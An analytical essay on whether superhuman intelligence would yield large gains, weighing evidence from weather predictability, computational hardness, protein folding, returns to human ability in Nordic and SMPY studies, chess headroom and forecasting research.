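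Suppose that halving the size of the smallest weather features we can measure extends forecasts by four days, halving it again adds two days, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before. The total gain will never reach eight days, however good the instruments become. For decades, most meteorologists accepted that forecasts had a limit of this kind, at about two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit on weather prediction. They report that the figure actually came from a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, which extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter for estimating the real limit. More recent simulations put it at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than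 20 within them.

For their own test, Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learned weather model. They began with the best reconstruction of the atmosphere at some moment in 2020, ran the model forward and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They then calculated how each number in the starting conditions had contributed to the error, adjusted the numbers slightly and ran the model again. They repeated this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones.

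They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of the year. The adjusted starts reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they extended the adjustment to 32 days. Forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns then stayed useful for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the ordinary ones for 33. After 15 days, the adjusted forecasts were about as accurate as the ordinary ones were after five.

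Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to choose the starting conditions, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. They describe the result as proof that such starting conditions exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in advance.

Even this claim may be too strong for the atmosphere itself, because the adjustments could partly compensate for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather can use only half of the adjusted data, which may explain part of the difference. GraphCast also divides the world into squares about 110 kilometres wide, so it leaves out the small disturbances in Lorenz's argument.

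Vonich and Hakim reply that the real atmosphere had all its small disturbances and their forecasts still matched it, so it must be predictable on large scales for at least this long. The average adjustment to the starting conditions was no larger than the usual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, which supports their argument because the adjusted conditions could well be close to the truth. But a flawed model might also match the weather for a month if its starting conditions were carefully chosen. The experiment is good evidence that the two-week limit is less certain than meteorologists thought, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence could forecast the weather a month ahead.

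### Hard problems and good enough answers

Another argument against much more capable machines rests on computational hardness. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 quadrillion routes to choose from, and the number grows rapidly with each added city. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also give a fast method for a huge class of other problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If designing minds or understanding nature is equally hard, the argument goes, even a vastly better computer could do only slightly more than people can.

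This argument has some merit. If each extra city doubles the work, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more cities in the same time.

The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, thinks that most steps of the argument are wrong. NP-hardness concerns the difficulty of finding exact answers to the worst cases, but most people have easier cases and will settle for a good answer. Specialised programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007, others had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. Finding the best route could take an enormous amount of computing, and few travellers would notice the improvement.

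Gwern also points out that two solvers can face the same steep rise in difficulty and still differ greatly in ability. Deciding who wins from a given Go position, on a board of any size, is at least as hard as the traveling salesman problem, yet machines now play Go far better than people. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that the question of whether NP-hard problems have fast solutions "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". To outdo people, machines would only need better rules of thumb than evolution gave us.

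The writer Ramez Naam applied the argument to Good's intelligence explosion. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its creators could then design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as those creators, or 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern replies that the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a successful AI could obtain more. This answers Naam's claim that later machines would get worse, though each improvement could still take more resources than the last.

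A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity No Bar to AI* objects that complexity is still a decent guide to what is difficult, especially for approximate answers to average cases. This is a fair objection because modern encryption, for example, depends on problems such as factoring very large numbers, where approximate answers are useless and which cryptographers believe are hard in typical cases too.

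Gwern observes that an attacker often doesn't have to solve the hard problem, such as factoring, that protects a system. According to the documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped Google's private cables and used court orders to obtain keys. Gwern thinks the exact difficulty of factoring is often one of the least important parts of a system's security.

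### Protein folding

Naam's examples of hard problems included protein folding. Predicting a protein's shape from physics means finding the lowest-energy arrangement of its chain of amino acids. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that this search is NP-hard in simplified models that treat the protein as a string of beads on a grid. Even in such a model, a chain of 100 beads has more than 10⁶⁰ possible shapes.

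In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold predicted most of the protein structures well, many of them about as accurately as a laboratory could determine them, without searching through every possible shape. The proofs that protein folding is computationally hard are still correct, but they cover every possible sequence of beads, which stand for amino acids, including sequences that no living thing would use. A cell can't search 10⁶⁰ shapes either, and most natural proteins have to fold reliably, often within seconds, so evolution has tended to eliminate the ones that get stuck.

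AlphaFold also used information that the simplified models leave out. It learned from published structures, and it compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across those proteins, they probably touch in the folded shape. AlphaFold could therefore predict the shape without finding the lowest energy or following the chain as it folds.

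AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, because it relies on information from those relatives. It often misses the effect of a single mutation, because the mutated protein still resembles its relatives. Some proteins switch between several shapes, and AlphaFold usually predicts only one of them. Others have long stretches with no fixed shape, so a single structure can't describe them accurately. AlphaFold also doesn't show how a protein reaches its final shape.

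Before AlphaFold, biologists were far below the best possible performance at predicting protein structures, though somebody who took the NP-hardness proofs as a limit on prediction would have expected them to be close to it. AlphaFold's success doesn't mean that every hard problem has a similar way around it. Biologists were fortunate that evolution had selected proteins that fold well and left so many related examples to compare.

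### How much of the predictable part people already use

To get from universal limits on prediction to a ceiling near human intelligence, one needs a further premise:

1. Some things are unpredictable, or impossible to work out, for every mind.
2. People already exploit most of what is predictable.
3. So a more capable mind would predict little that people can't.

The first premise is well supported. Pinball after 12 bounces is a good example, and Rule 30 may be another. But on its own this premise fails Yudkowsky's chimpanzee test, since chimpanzees can't predict the millionth row of Rule 30 either. The argument therefore depends on the second premise.

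People already predict some things as well as any intelligence could. Nobody can beat even odds on a fair coin, for example, and a child can match them. But predictions of protein structures were short of the limit until recently, and so were weather forecasts at almost any time in the past half-century, during which useful forecasts have lengthened by about a day per decade. It is harder to judge how close people are to the limit for political and social events, because forecasters have no equations from which to calculate it.

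The improvement in forecasts shows, at least, that forecasters had not reached the limit of what was predictable. A defender of a ceiling on intelligence could reply that the improvement came from satellites and supercomputers, while forecasters' brains stayed the same, but people had to design these tools.

The defender might also say that people found the easy regularities first and that the remaining ones are rare or useless. That could be true, and Wolfram's claim that there are infinitely many doesn't refute it. But nobody can count the regularities that people have missed. Before AlphaFold, a biologist might have wrongly concluded from decades of slow progress that few useful patterns were left in the data.

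Even if people did exploit nearly everything predictable, this would limit what better forecasting could gain them. That limit would block Good's argument only if designing machines also depended on predictions that nobody can make.

### Control without prediction

People can often control things they can't predict. When a metre-long stick stands upright on a fingertip, any tilt doubles about every fifth of a second, so an error of a tenth of a degree grows to ten degrees in little more than a second. Nobody could predict three seconds ahead which way the stick would fall if left alone. Yet a juggler can keep it up for minutes by watching it and moving a hand under it whenever it leans.

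A juggler can balance a stick upright by noticing each error and correcting it before it gets too large, which engineers call feedback. This works even though errors would soon ruin a long forecast of the stick's motion. Success depends on how quickly the juggler reacts. A stick a quarter as long falls in half the time, and below a certain length people can't keep up. A faster controller can balance shorter sticks, so instability leaves room for better than human performance in tasks like this.

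Small four-rotor drones, or quadcopters, are a practical example. According to Wolfram, people learned to fly helicopters but never managed to control quadcopters until digital controllers could do most of the adjusting. He thinks a human brain couldn't adjust so many things at once, and expects that a bigger brain could handle more.

One can also avoid the unpredictable part, as Heninger notes professional pinball players do. They catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, so it seldom enters the chaotic part of the table. Heninger sees this as a sign that chaos limits what a player can do. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replies that control usually works this way, and that it is foolish to get into situations that require performing like a genius.

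They are both partly right. The best pinball players score far more than beginners without predicting 12 bounces, so the limit on prediction doesn't cap the score. But if a game forced the ball to stay among the discs, without flippers or ramps, skill would soon stop helping. How much a more capable mind could achieve therefore depends on whether it can choose or change its surroundings. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots that navigate worse than people. Companies can put lines or barcodes on the floor instead of waiting for better robots.

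Gwern also cites Freeman Dyson's account of the mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured on weather prediction in about 1950. According to Dyson, von Neumann said that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones, though it is uncertain whether he used those words. More than seventy years later, nobody can steer a storm. Meteorologists can watch one continuously but have nothing powerful enough to redirect it by force. A small push in the right place might be enough, because the atmosphere is chaotic, but finding that place would require a good forecast of the push's effects.

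Learning from feedback also requires a chance to correct mistakes. If someone releases a new species on an island and it begins to wipe out the local birds, it may be too late to undo the mistake, however quickly they notice. Even a more capable mind would have to rely on its forecast for decisions like this.

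## What higher intelligence achieves among people

Researchers can check whether the most intelligent people achieve much more than everyone else. If they don't, a machine more intelligent than any person might not achieve much more either. The evidence concerns returns to intelligence, meaning how much success at a task rises with the ability of whoever does it.

### The shape of returns

All the numbers in this table are invented. They represent how well people at five levels of ability identify plants, do on a 20-question quiz and play chess.

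| Level of ability | Plant species identified | Quiz score out of 20 | Chance of beating a level-3 chess player | Chance of beating a level-5 chess player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 141 | 17 | 25% | 4% |
| 3 | 173 | 20 | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 200 | 20 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 224 | 20 | 90% | 50% |

With plants, each level adds fewer species than the one before, but the total keeps growing. In the quiz, returns stop rising at level 3, as they do in noughts and crosses once a player makes no mistakes. This is a ceiling on payoff, and a quiz with harder questions would separate the top three levels again.

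In chess, the benefit of skill depends on being ahead of rivals. A level-3 player wins half the time against an equal but only one time in ten against a level-5 player. If everyone moved up a level, nobody would win more often. A small lead can also bring a large reward, since a champion slightly better than the runner-up may get most of the money and attention.

### Chollet's argument from exceptional people

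In a passage that MIRI's reply quotes, Chollet argues that if the brain determined how well people solve problems, those with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems once thought unsolvable and "take over the world". The argument runs roughly like this:

1. If a better brain were enough for much greater achievement, people with exceptional IQs would achieve exceptional things in proportion.
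2. They don't.
3. So a machine with a superhuman brain, living in our world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

Saying that achievement does or doesn't rise "in proportion" to IQ has no clear meaning, because an IQ score ranks someone among other people. The average score is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15 points, so someone with an IQ of 130 scores higher than about 98% of people. That person isn't 30% more intelligent than average. Nobody can say how much achievement an IQ of 160 should bring, but one can still ask whether success stops rising above some level of ability.

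### Ability and earnings

Nearly all young men in Sweden used to take the same ability test for military service, which makes the country a good place to study what higher intelligence achieves. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the men's scores with their later wages. The sample was 59,387 men who took the test at 18 or 19 and whose careers the researchers followed for 11 years around the age of 40, according to details quoted in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023).

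Men with higher wages generally had higher scores, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. The pattern for the prestige of men's jobs was similar but weaker.

Keuschnigg and colleagues expected a plateau because family background and luck also affect careers, and an early success often leads to others. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a mathematical model by Denrell and Liu (2012) that shows how luck can have this effect. Simulated people go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. Those with the most successes are less skilled, on average, than those with somewhat fewer. Luck can't improve the results of exceptionally skilled people much, and moderately skilled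 people are far more common, so the lucky ones among them make up most of the top group.

The plateau doesn't quite address Chollet's premise, because it concerns the average ability of people at each income, while his premise concerns the average success of people at each level of ability. Suppose that 50 people in a town of 1,000 are exceptionally able, and that 10 of them get top jobs, as do 40 of the other 950. Exceptionally able people then hold only a fifth of the top jobs, but they are almost five times as likely as the others to get one.

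The Swedish test also had only nine possible scores. The highest score on such a scale covers roughly the top 4% of people, so the data can't show whether the most able person in a thousand earns more than the most able in thirty.

The pattern is different in neighbouring Finland and Norway, where Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces their summary. The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher in ability than men with median earnings, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1%. The relationship was steepest at the top, both when the researchers compared ability across earnings levels and when they compared earnings across ability levels.

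Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, gives more detail for Finland. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings were, on average, at about the 60th percentile of ability. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings averaged the 68th percentile of ability, and those in the top 1% averaged the 80th. Average earnings also rose with ability across the whole range, which is the comparison Chollet's premise requires.

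Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. He suggested it might arise because high earners can take some of their income as capital income, such as dividends, which wage data leave out. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that ability predicts capital income in Sweden much better than it predicts earnings from work, so the wage data may miss part of what able men gain. But when Terviö left business income out of the Finnish figures, the results hardly changed. He also wondered whether some future top earners in Sweden hadn't tried very hard on the test. A plateau that appears in Sweden but not in Finland or Norway is poor evidence that ability generally stops mattering above some level.

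### Other achievements

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, tested the common belief that intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 100 or 120. They compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life, using four studies that had followed representative groups totalling 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. On average, ability accounted for between 0.2% and 25.6% of the differences between people, depending on the kind of outcome. If ability stopped helping at some level, a curve would fit the data clearly better than a straight line. A curve explained only about an additional 0.1% of the differences, and they found no level at which higher scores stopped being useful.

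This is strong evidence against a threshold at 120 but weaker evidence about extreme ability, because a representative sample of this size contains only about five people from the top 1 in 10,000. Even at 25.6%, most of the differences between people have other causes, as Chollet would expect.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) has followed more than 5,000 very able people in five groups since 1971. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, researchers chose four of the groups by giving the SAT, a university entrance test for much older pupils, to children aged about 12. A test for their own age would have produced too many perfect scores to tell the children apart.

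The researchers looked up the patents and scientific publications of 1,586 participants who had been in the top 1% in mathematics before age 13. Among people with the same highest degree, those with higher childhood scores were more likely to have a patent or a publication. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, which reviews several such studies, likewise reports no sign of a threshold within the top 1% above which greater ability stops making a difference.

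*Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) reports that the 320 ablest participants, followed for ten years, pursued doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate. By age 38, 44% had a doctorate, according to Vanderbilt University (2014), and the group had produced 392 scientific and technical publications and 820 patents and contributions to software. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) reports similar results for 259 equally able children whom Duke University had identified separately. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents.

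Ability may not explain all of this. Children in talent searches often have ambitious parents, and a high score can bring scholarships and encouragement. The comparison within the top 1% is less open to this objection, because everyone in it took the test early and did well.

Chollet is right that most exceptionally able people lead ordinary lives. More than half of the 320 people in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) sample had no doctorate at 38. But his argument holds only if the returns to higher intelligence are very small, and the SMPY results suggest that they remain substantial even among the top 1 in 10,000.

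### Why income, fame and discovery give different answers

Income depends heavily on the work people choose. An excellent mathematician may prefer a university to a bank and earn far less. Linköping University (2023) reports that in the Swedish study, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors and judges were unrelated to their ability. Pay can also rise without a change in ability. Böhm and colleagues, in *Since You’re So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found that wages in Swedish finance rose sharply while the talent of its workers did not improve.

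Fame depends even more on being ahead of rivals. People remember only a few physicists, and they tend to pay attention to those who are already well known. Luck can therefore have the same effect as in Denrell and Liu's model, and the most famous person in a field may not be the most able.

Discovery is less of a contest, since one person's theorem doesn't usually prevent someone else from proving another. Small advantages can also multiply. Suppose an invention takes eight steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. Someone who gets each step right half the time succeeds once in 256 attempts, while someone who does so 60% of the time succeeds about once in 60, more than four times as often. Terviö cites Finnish data in which about 7% of men with the top score in visual and spatial reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

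Good's argument is about designing machines, which is far more like inventing than like earning a salary or becoming famous. Patents and publications are therefore better evidence about it than wages, although their number is a poor guide to how important each one is.

### From people to all minds

Even if returns to higher intelligence were nearly flat among people, they might be large over a wider range. On a beach, someone whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the water sees a horizon about 4.5 kilometres away, and someone whose eyes are at 1.9 metres sees one about 4.9 kilometres away. From an airliner at 10,000 metres, the horizon is more than 350 kilometres away. The distance grows with the square root of the height, so returns diminish all the way up, as they do for plants in the table.

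Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's reply that human intelligence covers a similarly narrow range. Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast. It also could not have contained a complex new mechanism that others lacked, because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If a mechanism needed ten parts and half the population had each part, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection would hardly favour any of the parts, since each would usually be useless without the rest. So a complex mechanism can become established only if nearly everyone has all its parts. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same model, with the same engine and slightly different ornaments.

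If he is right, the achievements of exceptional people reveal little about a machine with a different design. Yudkowsky considers a mind 100 times the size of John von Neumann's and a million times as fast. Von Neumann would presumably have been just as impressive whether such a mind could do extraordinary things or very little, so his career hardly helps us decide which is true. AlphaGo Zero's results also show that the best human performance needn't be a limit.

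The same caution applies to expecting machines to achieve a great deal because returns to intelligence are still rising among the most able people. Returns could rise steadily through the human range and level off just above it. Data about people can refute the claim that ability stops mattering at an IQ of 120, but they can't show what happens far above the human range.

### Von Neumann, Newton and Einstein

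Chollet says that exceptionally intelligent people don't solve major outstanding problems in practice. Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, answered, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" All three did solve such problems. Newton explained the motions of the planets and the tides with a single law of gravity, which Einstein replaced with a better theory. Von Neumann helped to found game theory and to design some of the first modern computers.

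Aaronson's list is limited evidence about returns in general, because he chose three people who succeeded and no one has a list of equally able people who achieved little. Chollet thinks there are many such people. Newton's IQ is also unknown, since he died almost two centuries before the first intelligence tests. The examples show that exceptional people sometimes achieve exceptional things, but not how often.

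They also fit well with Yudkowsky's view that human brains are nearly alike. If Einstein's brain was almost the same as anyone else's, a tiny difference was enough for him to achieve far more in physics than most people could.

### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein on a scale of intelligence, in that order. He puts the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point, far above the chimpanzee. If he is right, a machine that reached the village idiot's level might overtake Einstein very soon afterwards.

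AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the range of human intelligence is wide compared with the range below it. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, found in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the worst. Machines have also taken a long time to cross the human range in some games. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for the world champion, and programs took roughly forty years to go from 1,300 to 2,800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range.

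Neither kind of evidence measures general intelligence directly. A tenfold gap in productivity could come from small advantages that multiply, as in the eight-step example, and AI Impacts accepts that learning and other skills may explain part of it. How quickly machines improve also depends on how hard people work on them and which methods they know. Go programs improved slowly for decades, and as of September 2015 none was publicly known to have beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

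AI Impacts argues that human brains can be very alike and still differ widely in ability because of harmful mutations, which appear in every generation and which natural selection removes only gradually. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it much worse, but this doesn't show that the machine is easy to improve. Runners also have very similar bodies, yet the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

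The blogger Scott Alexander tries to reconcile the two views in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He first considers whether brains are badly suited to games like chess. He imagines a child whose powerful computer is locked to run only the building game Minecraft, so she has to build a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks to do her homework. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and the best players may just have found better ways to use the brain's power. Driving seems to count against this explanation, because brains ought to be well suited to it, yet when Alexander wrote, self-driving cars seemed to be stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

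Alexander also suggests that humans are so far above all other animals that even a small proportional difference between people is large on the animal scale. In his comparison, two kinds of blue whale differ more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do. He offers the variation in people's brain volumes as weak support, but admits that he finds the idea hard to believe.

If Alexander is right, studies of people cover more of the scale than Yudkowsky thinks, and a plateau in human achievement would be more informative. But evolution would also have raised intelligence far above an ape's in a few million years. Alexander infers that intelligence must be easy to increase once a brain has the right basic design, which counts against the view that humans are near a ceiling. The inference isn't certain, because a rapid rise can end suddenly, and AI Impacts explicitly leaves open how far above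 humans intelligence could go.

Even without a new design, however, human brains free of harmful mutations might surpass those of the ablest people. Everyone carries many such mutations, so no living person shows what a brain without them could do. Alexander mentions a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering, taken to its logical conclusion, could make people a hundred standard deviations more intelligent than average. This figure assumes that the effects of many genetic differences would keep adding up far beyond the range in which they have been measured, so it is open to the same objection as any other extrapolation from people. But even a tenth of that gain would put someone far above von Neumann.

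## Tasks said to leave no room above human performance

Even if far more capable minds are possible, people may already do some tasks about as well as they can be done. Greater intelligence would then give a machine little or no advantage at those tasks. A task's headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance, and for most tasks nobody knows how large it is.

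### How to measure headroom

Room above human performance is easiest to measure when the best possible score is known. In 2010, researchers proved by computer that every position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. People who race to solve the cube typically use 50 or 60 moves, mainly because they don't have time to look for shorter solutions. In contests that give people an hour to find the shortest solution they can, the best come within a few moves of the optimum.

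Most tasks have no known best score, but a contest can still show that there is room above human performance. If one player reliably beats the human champion and another reliably beats that player, there was plenty of room above the champion. This happened in Go, where one version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and AlphaGo Zero then beat that version 100–0. These results give only a minimum for the room above human play, since nobody knows how much better than AlphaGo Zero a player could be.

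A test with human-written answers can't show whether there is room above human performance. Suppose a hospital tests a program on 1,000 X-rays and counts a diagnosis as correct when it matches that of a panel of doctors. If the panel got 50 of them wrong, a program that never makes a mistake would score 95%, while one that copies the panel's mistakes would score 100%. Even if the panel made no mistakes, a program slightly better than the doctors and one vastly better would both score 100%. The ARC puzzles have a similar limit because they use human performance as the standard. To avoid this limit, examiners need to grade answers by something other than their own opinion, such as a later event, the result of a game or a proof that anyone can check.

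Beating the best humans on such a test still doesn't prove greater ability. A burglar can open a safe by deducing the combination or by quickly trying all 1,000 possibilities. A machine may likewise win by thinking better, thinking faster or making more attempts.

### Chess

Chess is the clearest case of headroom. Players have ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how many points a player will score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth 1/2:

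expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the opponent's rating minus the player's. A player expects to score 0.5 against an equally rated opponent and about 0.09 against one rated 400 points higher.

The highest human chess rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, reached in 2014. The best programs are rated around 3,600. By the rating formula, Carlsen at his peak would score less than two points in a hundred games against them. This comparison is rough because the programs' ratings come mostly from games against one another. But Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), write that no meaningful competition is possible between the best human players and a program on an ordinary laptop. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a program could consistently beat a program alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since the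 appearance of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, presumably because the person would have nothing to add.

Chess also seems to have a point, far above human play, beyond which playing better hardly improves results. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, almost every game at the top level now ends in a draw. Organisers of tournaments between programs often make them start from unbalanced positions, because the programs would otherwise draw nearly every game. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no serious mistakes.

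Ratings become uninformative near such a ceiling. A program that wins two games in a hundred and draws the rest scores 51%, which gives it a lead of only seven rating points, even if it evaluates positions much better than its opponent. Frequent draws don't prove that play is perfect, though, since two programs with the same weakness would also draw.

Much of a chess program's advantage is speed. If a program examines a million positions in a second, a person examining one position a second would need more than eleven days without sleep to do the same. Modern programs also judge each position very well, and people can't match them in the time any game allows.

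### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines are far ahead in chess, but think few important tasks resemble it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that speed is a notable human weakness but that most work doesn't require fast reactions or long series of rapid calculations. When it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and keep overall control.

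In many other tasks, they think, people are already close to the limit set by irreducible error, the error that remains because the outcome is partly a matter of chance. They name two such tasks and make a prediction about each:

1. AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.
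2. AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

These predictions are about a ceiling on payoff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They admit that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. If a machine wins only by being more patient or better calibrated, the two sides could disagree about whether the prediction has failed.

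In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his co-authors agree that some error is irreducible but see no reason to place the limit at the human level. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. They compare believing that today's champion has reached the limit to seeing the fastest human run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

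But a series of new champions doesn't show that the limit is far away. Suppose that people's scores at a task are spread evenly between 0 and 100. On average, the best of 100 people will score about 99 and the best of a million about 99.9999. Larger groups keep producing new champions, but nobody can beat a typical best of 100 by much more than a point. Alexander and his co-authors think that human talent has a long tail, with rare people far ahead of everyone else, which would make this example unrealistic. But talent may be distributed differently across tasks, so a long tail in chess doesn't imply one in forecasting.

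The AI Futures Project reply makes a better argument from evolution. Our ancestors did not evolve under pressure to estimate the probabilities of foreign election results accurately, so it would be a coincidence if human brains were as good at this as any mind could be. This makes a limit at exactly the human level unlikely, but it doesn't show how much room there is above it. The reply concedes that there may not be much room in forecasting, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose this example well.

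### Whether ability matters less over long horizons

Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect that AI will have little room to outperform humans in some of the most important decisions. They assume that AI will become far better than today's humans in many fields, but they think that superior information processing helps less as the horizon gets longer. An engineer can show the merits of a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a company can't do the same for its strategy for the next decade.

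A simple model shows why. Suppose that when a river is above or below its usual level, nine-tenths of the difference remains the next day, and that everything else affecting the level is random. A forecaster who understands the river perfectly and knows today's level can explain 81% of the variation in tomorrow's level, 35% of the variation five days ahead and 12% ten days ahead. Thirty days ahead, she can explain only about 0.2%, so she does hardly better than someone who always predicts the usual level.

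Barak and Edelman compare two hypothetical firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect an AI engineer to be far better than an unaided human one, but think the AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any, over the human one. They see little evidence that long, elaborate strategies of moves and countermoves work in a world as unpredictable as ours.

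Some aspects of the distant future are predictable. A demographer can estimate how many 60-year-olds a country will have in twenty years, because nearly all of them are already alive, even though she can't predict next month's headlines. A long-term planner can rely on slow processes like this and leave the rest open.

Long-term success also doesn't have to depend on long forecasts. If two firms start out equal and one grows 1% more than the other each month, it will be more than three times as large after ten years, even if its managers never look more than a month ahead. If AI makes better short-term decisions, as Barak and Edelman expect, the gains could accumulate in the same way, though the human chief executive in their example would also have AI advisers for many of those decisions.

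Barak and Edelman also appeal to ability scores from the Swedish army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores. But these averages only describe who becomes a leader. They don't measure how much better a company would do under a more able leader. Among chief executives, average scores rose with the size of the company, from 0.4 in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest.

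Barak and Edelman think it unlikely that companies would pay chief executives so much and still overlook more capable ones. They assume that boards can tell which executives are good, but they write in the same essay that people seldom agree on how to evaluate them. If results are that hard to judge, companies could keep choosing the wrong people for a long time.

### Forecasting

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, one version adds the squared errors of the probabilities given to the two answers. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if it happens and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.5.

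A perfect forecaster usually can't score zero. If an event really has an 80% chance of happening, the best forecast is 80%, and its average score is

0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32

This 0.32 is irreducible error. One can work it out for a weighted coin from many flips. But an election happens only once, so nobody knows the true chance of each result, and nobody can calculate how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable.

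Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), addresses the problem using research on human expertise. The psychologist James Shanteau listed professions whose members perform well, including weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians, and professions whose members perform badly, including stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts. Weather forecasters repeat the same task and soon find out whether they were right, while an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of question each time and never learn the answer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein added that feedback is useless unless the field has stable regularities to learn, and they thought long-term political events have practically none.

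An analyst's poor record alone therefore doesn't show whether greater intelligence would help. There may be no regularities to find, in which case it wouldn't. Or there may be regularities that people have failed to learn because they got so little feedback, in which case a better learner could outperform them.

The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, provides some evidence for the second. It scored thousands of volunteers on questions such as whether Greece would leave the EU by a certain date. According to Sotala, the best of them, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, had a Brier score of 0.25 at the end of the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. So more skilled forecasters could make useful predictions further ahead, at least for events less than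 a year away. Accuracy fell towards chance for events three to five years away.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project uses this history to argue that people looking for the limit of human forecasting would have set it too low, by picking professional pundits in 1980 and individual superforecasters in 2010. Teams and better ways of combining forecasts have since raised the standard again.

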